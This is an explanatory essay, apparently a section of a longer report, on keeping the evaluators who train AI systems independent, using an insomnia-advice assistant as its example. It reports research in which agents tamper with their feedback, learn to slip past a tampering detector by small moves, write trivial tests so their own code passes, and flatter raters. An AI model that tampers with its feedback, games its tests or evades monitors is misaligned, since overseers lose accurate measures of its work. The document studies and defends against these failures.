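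The same gap limits the case against the clinicians' work. OpenAI's figures don't show that ChatGPT learned to exploit the clinicians, and the October update may well have saved lives.

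## Ways to keep evaluators independent, and how they have fared

OpenAI's clinicians would be a stronger check on ChatGPT if the same network hadn't supplied both the ideal responses and the ratings. Evaluators are independent, in the sense that matters for a training target, when the optimizer can affect their verdicts only through the merits of what they judge. For the insomnia assistant, that requires three things:

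- The assistant can't change how the physician judges replies, or what she sees of them.
- Whoever checks the assistant doesn't make the same mistakes as the evaluator whose scores trained it.
- Nobody who gains from a good verdict chooses the physician or controls her pay.

An evaluator can easily meet some of these conditions and not others. A physician who lives in another country, is paid by a regulator, and has never seen the assistant's transcripts might still share her profession's tendency to overrate replies that cite a guideline.

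### Asking about an action the system didn't take

Uesato and colleagues developed decoupled approval to prevent feedback tampering, in which a system raises its reward by influencing whoever supplies the feedback. Normally a system acts and then receives feedback on that action. If the action inflates the feedback, the system learns to repeat the action.

One remedy would be to describe every action to a supervisor before carrying it out, when it can't yet have influenced her. But the system would have to wait for her at every step. Decoupled approval tries to get the same benefit without the wait:

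1. The policy draws two actions independently, using the same probabilities for both.
2. The system carries out one of them.
3. The supervisor says how much she approves of the other, taking its long-term consequences into account.
4. Training makes the action she rated more or less likely, depending on her approval, and ignores the one the system carried out.

Suppose the insomnia assistant can send plain advice or add a cheerful note to the physician. The note puts her in a generous mood, so she adds 3 points to whatever she rates next. In her normal mood, she would give plain advice 6 points and the note 4. The policy currently chooses each option half the time.

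| | Plain advice | Cheerful note |
|---|---|---|
| Her approval in a normal mood | 6 | 4 |
| Average score if she rates the action carried out | 6 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Average score if she rates a separately drawn action | 6 + 1.5 = 7.5 | 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 |

Training with ordinary feedback favours the note. With decoupled approval, the note still inflates her scores, but equally for both actions, so plain advice keeps its two-point lead.

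The general argument is short. Write k for the action she rates, δ(k) for her undisturbed approval of it, and c for the disturbance caused by the action the system carried out. The term ∇log π(k) is the direction in which to adjust the policy to make k more likely. The average adjustment is then

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)].

The disturbance drops out because c is independent of k and ∇log π(k) averages to zero. The policy therefore learns, on average, what it would have learned if tampering were impossible.

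This proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action. Uesato and colleagues think the assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise their own ratings more than those of other actions. Suppose the assistant uses its note to argue that physicians should welcome such notes, which adds 5 points to her rating of notes but nothing to her rating of plain advice. If the policy sends the note half of the time, notes average 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 points, more than the 6 for plain advice. If it sends the note one time in five, they average only 5 points, and training discourages them. The two options tie when the policy sends the note 40 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues likewise suspect that their method could handle self-aggrandizing actions if the policy rarely chooses them.

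Decoupling is also less useful for a chatbot than for a robot. The physician has to read a reply to rate it, so a persuasive reply sways her even if the system never sends it to a patient. Decoupling can protect her rating from what the assistant does elsewhere, such as steering a transcript towards a lenient colleague, but not from the reply itself.

### The test in REALab

Most simulations deliver rewards through a channel that the agent can't touch. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world without such a channel. That world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw like any other object. Moving one block makes the next reading wrong, and moving the other makes all later readings wrong as well. Kumar and colleagues compare the blocks to the user of a personal assistant, who might give higher ratings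 once the assistant has made her addicted to games.

In the main test, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each and can then open a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the reading ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
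| Ordinary rewards, read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out (two algorithms) | 18% and 26% | 13.4 and 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (two algorithms) | 6% and 12% | 13.7 and 11.9 |
| Ordinary rewards, through a channel the agent can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 percent rate probably reflects accidents. One of the decoupled algorithms had the same rate.

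Most of the improvement over ordinary rewards came from using approval, not from decoupling. Approval alone reduced tampering from 78 percent to 18 or 26 percent. Agents trained on approval looked only one step ahead, so they had no reason to seek out the blocks, but they still threw them when they happened to pass by. Decoupling removed more than half of the remaining tampering.

Detecting tampering may not solve the problem, because an agent can learn to evade the detector. The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent trained without it. But an agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without triggering it in 46 percent of episodes. The simulated booking assistant got past a second evaluator in much the same way when it stopped lying and began discouraging its users.

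The test favoured decoupled approval because the approval came from a network that had learned from the true rewards, so the supervisor was nearly always right about what the agent should do. Training also took about 100 million steps, far more than any group of physicians could rate. Physicians would also find decoupled ratings harder to give, because they would have to judge replies that no patient received and could never learn how a patient responded to them.

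### Short-horizon training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use approval to prevent a system from learning plans that spread a trick over several steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training credits an action with the reward it brings now and with the rewards that follow later. The name MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Under this method, training credits an action only with

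immediate reward + the overseer's approval,

where the approval is her forecast of how useful the action will be. She may think as far ahead as she likes, but she may not wait to see what happens.

The output that lowered the physician's approval by 0.1 and raised it by 0.05 in each of ten later rounds has a net gain of 0.4 under ordinary long-horizon training, but a loss of 0.1 under MONA. The assistant could still earn some reward for the lesson if the physician foresaw its effect on her and approved, but that is much less worrying. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the present state, reward and approval, but not later ones.

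In one MONA experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program that had to pass them. The tests were rewarded for being valid and correct, not for how much they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, so a passing program was trivial to write. It scored highly during training but did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower during training but did much better on the separate tests. Each method had ten runs. The experiment has only two steps, but it is relevant to any assistant that helps write a rubric someone later uses to judge it.

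Farquhar and colleagues also found that multi-step tricks can return if the approval depends on outcomes. This is a problem for advice about well-being, because the physician's main handicap is not knowing how patients slept. If she raises her approval whenever a patient later reports sleeping better, the assistant again has a reason to influence what patients report.

The method reduces performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a winning move that baffled the best human players, and an overseer who had to approve each move in advance might have rejected it. A MONA assistant would not discover a treatment for insomnia that works for reasons no physician understands. Farquhar and colleagues therefore didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited. They mention that the agent could explain each action before the overseer rates it, but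 warn that this can make the overseer easier to exploit within a single step.

Neither method helps when the physician's judgment is already mistaken. She rated the reassuring response B at 0.9 and the more beneficial response A at 0.7. Decoupled approval passes these ratings to the optimizer unchanged, and MONA compares them without looking ahead, so B scores higher under both. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot solve sycophancy. Someone with different blind spots has to notice that B is worse.

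### Judges from other model families

A held-out judge scores the policy's outputs but has no influence on its training. It is useful to the extent that its errors differ from those of the training judge. In the earlier example of a thousand sampled replies, the winning reply had a benefit of 2.3 points but the training judge scored it 4.6, so half of its score was error. The score a held-out judge would give this reply depends on how strongly the two judges' errors correlate.

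| Correlation between the judges' errors | Held-out judge's expected verdict | Share of the inflation it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | All |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | Half |
| 0.8 | 4.1 | One fifth |
| 1 | 4.6 | None |

Model judges are likely to give correlated verdicts even when they come from different companies, because developers train their models on much the same public text and then on the ratings of people who tend to prefer long, confident answers. Some developers also train models on the outputs of other models.

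Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three judges from three companies, and their results provide some evidence both for and against the independence of judges from different companies. The panel rejected much of what the weak training judge had credited, so it can't have shared all of that judge's errors. But measured against the panel, each of the five models considered as training judges gave undeserved credit more often than it withheld deserved credit. On science questions, for example, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 20 percent of criteria and wrongly refused 4 percent. If the panel's members are also a little too generous, a comparison with them will miss some of the undeserved credit.

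They took the similar mix of failures under the weak and strong judges as a sign that the difficulty lies in checking rubrics rather than in one model's blind spots. But both judges came from OpenAI, so their training may have given them the same tendencies. A strong judge from another company would have made the comparison more informative.

Developers don't train on the better judge mainly because of its cost. The panel needs three calls to expensive models for each criterion of each response. *Rubric Dropout* used its held-out judge only every 20 training steps because that judge cost at least twenty times as much per word as the training judge.

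It is also hard to keep a judge held out. If the developer uses the judge's scores to decide when to stop training, which version to release and which rubric to keep, those scores help select the policy. This selection is much weaker than training, since it might involve a few dozen choices instead of millions, but it will tend to favour versions that the judge overrates.

### Rubrics that change during training

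A policy can more easily exploit a criterion that is always present. Suppose the insomnia rubric rewards "clear organization", and the judge accepts any reply with headings. A policy that learns to write headings then gets the credit at every training step. To counter this, *Rubric Dropout* (August 2026) tests leaving out a random part of the rubric at each step. At least three criteria always remain, and all 16 replies to the same request are graded on the same criteria, so they can be compared fairly.

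The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on model-written medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They then tested the trained models on other questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the held-out judge. The medical test was HealthBench-Hard, which has 1,000 conversations with physician-written rubrics, and the science test was ResearchQA.

Without dropout, the held-out judge's medical score for the largest policy peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72 percent. The table gives the held-out judge's average scores late in training (steps 400 to 600).

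| Parameters | Medical: no dropout | Medical: 30% dropped | Medical: 50% dropped | Science: no dropout | Science: 30% dropped | Science: 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The gains in science are fairly large, but those in medicine are small and may be partly luck, since nearly every figure comes from a single run. The largest medical gain in the table came from the 4-billion-parameter model with half of the criteria dropped, and it disappeared when the researchers repeated the run. The model scored 26.2 the first time and 23.1 the second, compared with 23.2 without dropout.

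Dropout mostly slowed the decline and hardly changed a policy's best score. Without dropout, the largest policy peaked at 31.2 in medicine and 67.5 in science, both higher than its late scores with dropout. A developer who stopped training at the peak would therefore have done better than one who added dropout and kept going. But finding the peak requires a held-out judge or some other warning signal, so dropout is useful to a developer who has neither.

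It is not entirely clear why the method works. On average, leaving out criteria at random shrinks every reply's lead over the others by the same proportion, so a reply with false credit keeps its advantage. But it also makes scores noisier, especially for replies that depend on a single heavily weighted criterion. The researchers suggest that this noise slows the learning of narrow tricks more than it slows broad improvement, though they call this an intuition, not an established mechanism.

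Rubrics often repeat a requirement across several criteria, which makes dropout less effective. If three criteria all reward a fixed rising time and each has an even chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. The researchers therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a unit. This improved the late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in the runs they compared. The largest gain again came from the medical runs of the 4-billion-parameter model, but an earlier pair of runs in that setting had favoured ordinary dropout by about a point.

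Dropout needs no extra calls to the judge, but it sometimes leaves out important criteria. In some steps, the insomnia assistant could recommend alcohol without losing its 10 points. When the researchers dropped 60 percent of the criteria, the medical score fell slightly below the score without dropout. Dropout also does not correct the judge's own errors. With half of the criteria dropped, the training judge still gave credit that the held-out judge refused on 37 percent of medical criteria, down from 40 percent.

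Dropout also cannot supply a criterion that nobody wrote, such as a warning against long naps. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for such omissions before training starts. One agent tries to write a bad reply that gets full marks, such as one that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. If a second agent confirms that the reply has a serious defect, a third revises the rubric so that the reply loses marks. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without a change.

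Across nine test sets, the repaired rubrics picked the better of two responses 77 percent of the time on average, compared with 70 percent for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt and 74 percent for the best competing method. But the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, proposed the attacks, judged quality and made the repairs. If it lacks the information that long naps undermine the treatment, it is unlikely to propose the attack and may not recognize the defect. A sleep specialist could take over one of these tasks, but that would bring back the expense that model-written rubrics are meant to avoid.

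### Fresh raters, blind rating and measured outcomes

A developer can also bring in physicians who had no part in training the assistant, to see whether the original ones have grown used to its style. Fresh raters protect much less against habits that physicians share. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the trained models misled evaluators who had no part in training them. New raters also need training, and the more closely a developer trains them to agree with the old ones, the less independent they become.

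Blind rating hides information that could bias a verdict, such as which model version wrote a reply or what score a model judge gave it. Hiding the judge's score should help considerably, given how much GPT-4's suggestions swayed the crowdworkers who reviewed them. Hiding the version is less reliable, because a physician who has read thousands of replies may recognize the newest model by its tone. Blinding also removes useful context. A rater who doesn't know that the patient has already tried getting up at a fixed time may overrate a reply that recommends it.

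Measured outcomes can reveal even a mistake that a whole profession shares. To compare two versions of the assistant, the developer could randomly assign patients to one or the other and record their sleep two months later. Suppose the better version improves sleep by a fifth of a standard deviation, a small but worthwhile effect. By the usual statistical standards, the developer would need about 400 patients per version for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Such a trial is feasible before a major release but not for each of the millions of replies that a policy produces in training.

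It may therefore be better to use outcomes to test the evaluators. If the replies that physicians rate highly don't lead to better sleep, the developer knows that the ratings need work. The assistant could still influence the measured outcomes. Sedatives can lengthen recorded sleep, and if the developer relies on patients' own reports, the assistant might persuade them that they slept well. Patients who do badly may also stop replying, which makes the version that drove them away look better than it is.

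### Evaluators who get help from AI

As replies become longer and more technical, a physician may need help checking them. An AI assistant could look up drug interactions or point out weak arguments. This might make her verdicts more accurate, but they would also depend on a model whose errors may resemble those of the model she is judging.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of this trade-off. Each question had two possible answers, and the topics were contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language, so most participants knew little about them. Participants learned that the AI system was usually but not always right. It actually answered three quarters of the questions correctly.

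In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions on their own and then again after questioning a language model. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, but they would have reached 75 percent by copying the model's answers.

Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made no clear difference overall, but when the model was wrong, the people who had read both sides were more accurate than the others. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating, but it covers the cases where a check is valuable.

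The second study gave people more time and better tools. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions, reading GPT-4's answer and reasoning and then researching the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could investigate to test its answer. Those with the list got 73 percent right and those without it got 74 percent, so the list made no real difference.

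Participants' research tended to make them more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This happened even among those who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gained confidence whenever they found support for any part of GPT-4's reasoning, even if the part that mattered was mistaken. A physician could make the same mistake by confirming that a guideline exists without checking whether it applies to the patient.

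Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73 percent, about the same as those with help, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers. The group is too small to show that AI help held the best researchers back, but the results suggest that it made people's scores more alike.

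Average accuracy is a poor guide to how useful such a check is. Suppose a model judge is right about 75 of 100 replies. A physician who always copies it is also right about 75 but corrects none of its mistakes. A physician who is right only 70 percent of the time, but whose errors are independent of the judge's, would correct 17 or 18 of its 25 mistakes. She would disagree with the judge on about 40 replies, which the developer could ask a specialist to review.

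Physicians may still benefit from AI help. Recchia and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI. A sleep specialist might therefore benefit from assistance with insomnia, where she can recognize a bad suggestion, but rely on it too much for an unfamiliar drug. She could also record her own verdict before she sees the model's, which would take some time but preserve an independent opinion for comparison.

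Even that may not be enough. Recchia and colleagues point out that an evaluator who believes a model is very capable can often guess its answer, and may lean towards that answer before she sees it. The model in their study also had not been trained to convince participants. A policy trained on physicians' approval might be harder to check, especially if the physician's AI assistant comes from the same base model.

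### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Optimizers and honest mistakes can distort an evaluation, but so can the people who run it, since some of them want a good result. A developer that hires physicians as evaluators can stop hiring the strict ones, and a physician who hopes for more work may notice which verdicts please the company. If the lenient physicians stay and the strict ones leave, the average verdict will become more favorable, even if the developer never asks anyone to lie and every physician is honest.

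Economists have tested a solution to a similar problem in environmental auditing. In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting plants had to commission audits of their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomized trial with 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated the measurements at a random selection of plants. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate they were.

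Under the old system, auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Under the new system, they were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants with reformed audits also reduced their pollution. The trial tested the changes together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

The same arrangement could work for physicians who rate an AI system. An outside body could assign them at random, pay them from a fund that all developers pay into, and check a sample of their verdicts. The body would need money, staff, and some authority over developers who would prefer to choose their own raters.

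The checks would be the hardest part to copy. A technician can remeasure a chimney's emissions and get close to the truth, but a second physician who rereads a transcript only adds another opinion, and may make the same mistake as the first. The nearest equivalent would be to contact some of the patients and ask how they slept. Without that, random assignment and central payment would remove the physician's reason to please the developer, but the policy could still exploit her honest mistakes.

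In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. Both promises are voluntary, and their value will depend partly on who selects the evaluators and who can dismiss them. Like Illinois's audit law, they concern safety, not whether users benefit. An evaluator who looks for dangerous capabilities, or checks that a company follows its own safety rules, wouldn't normally find out whether the company's chatbot gives advice that helps people sleep.
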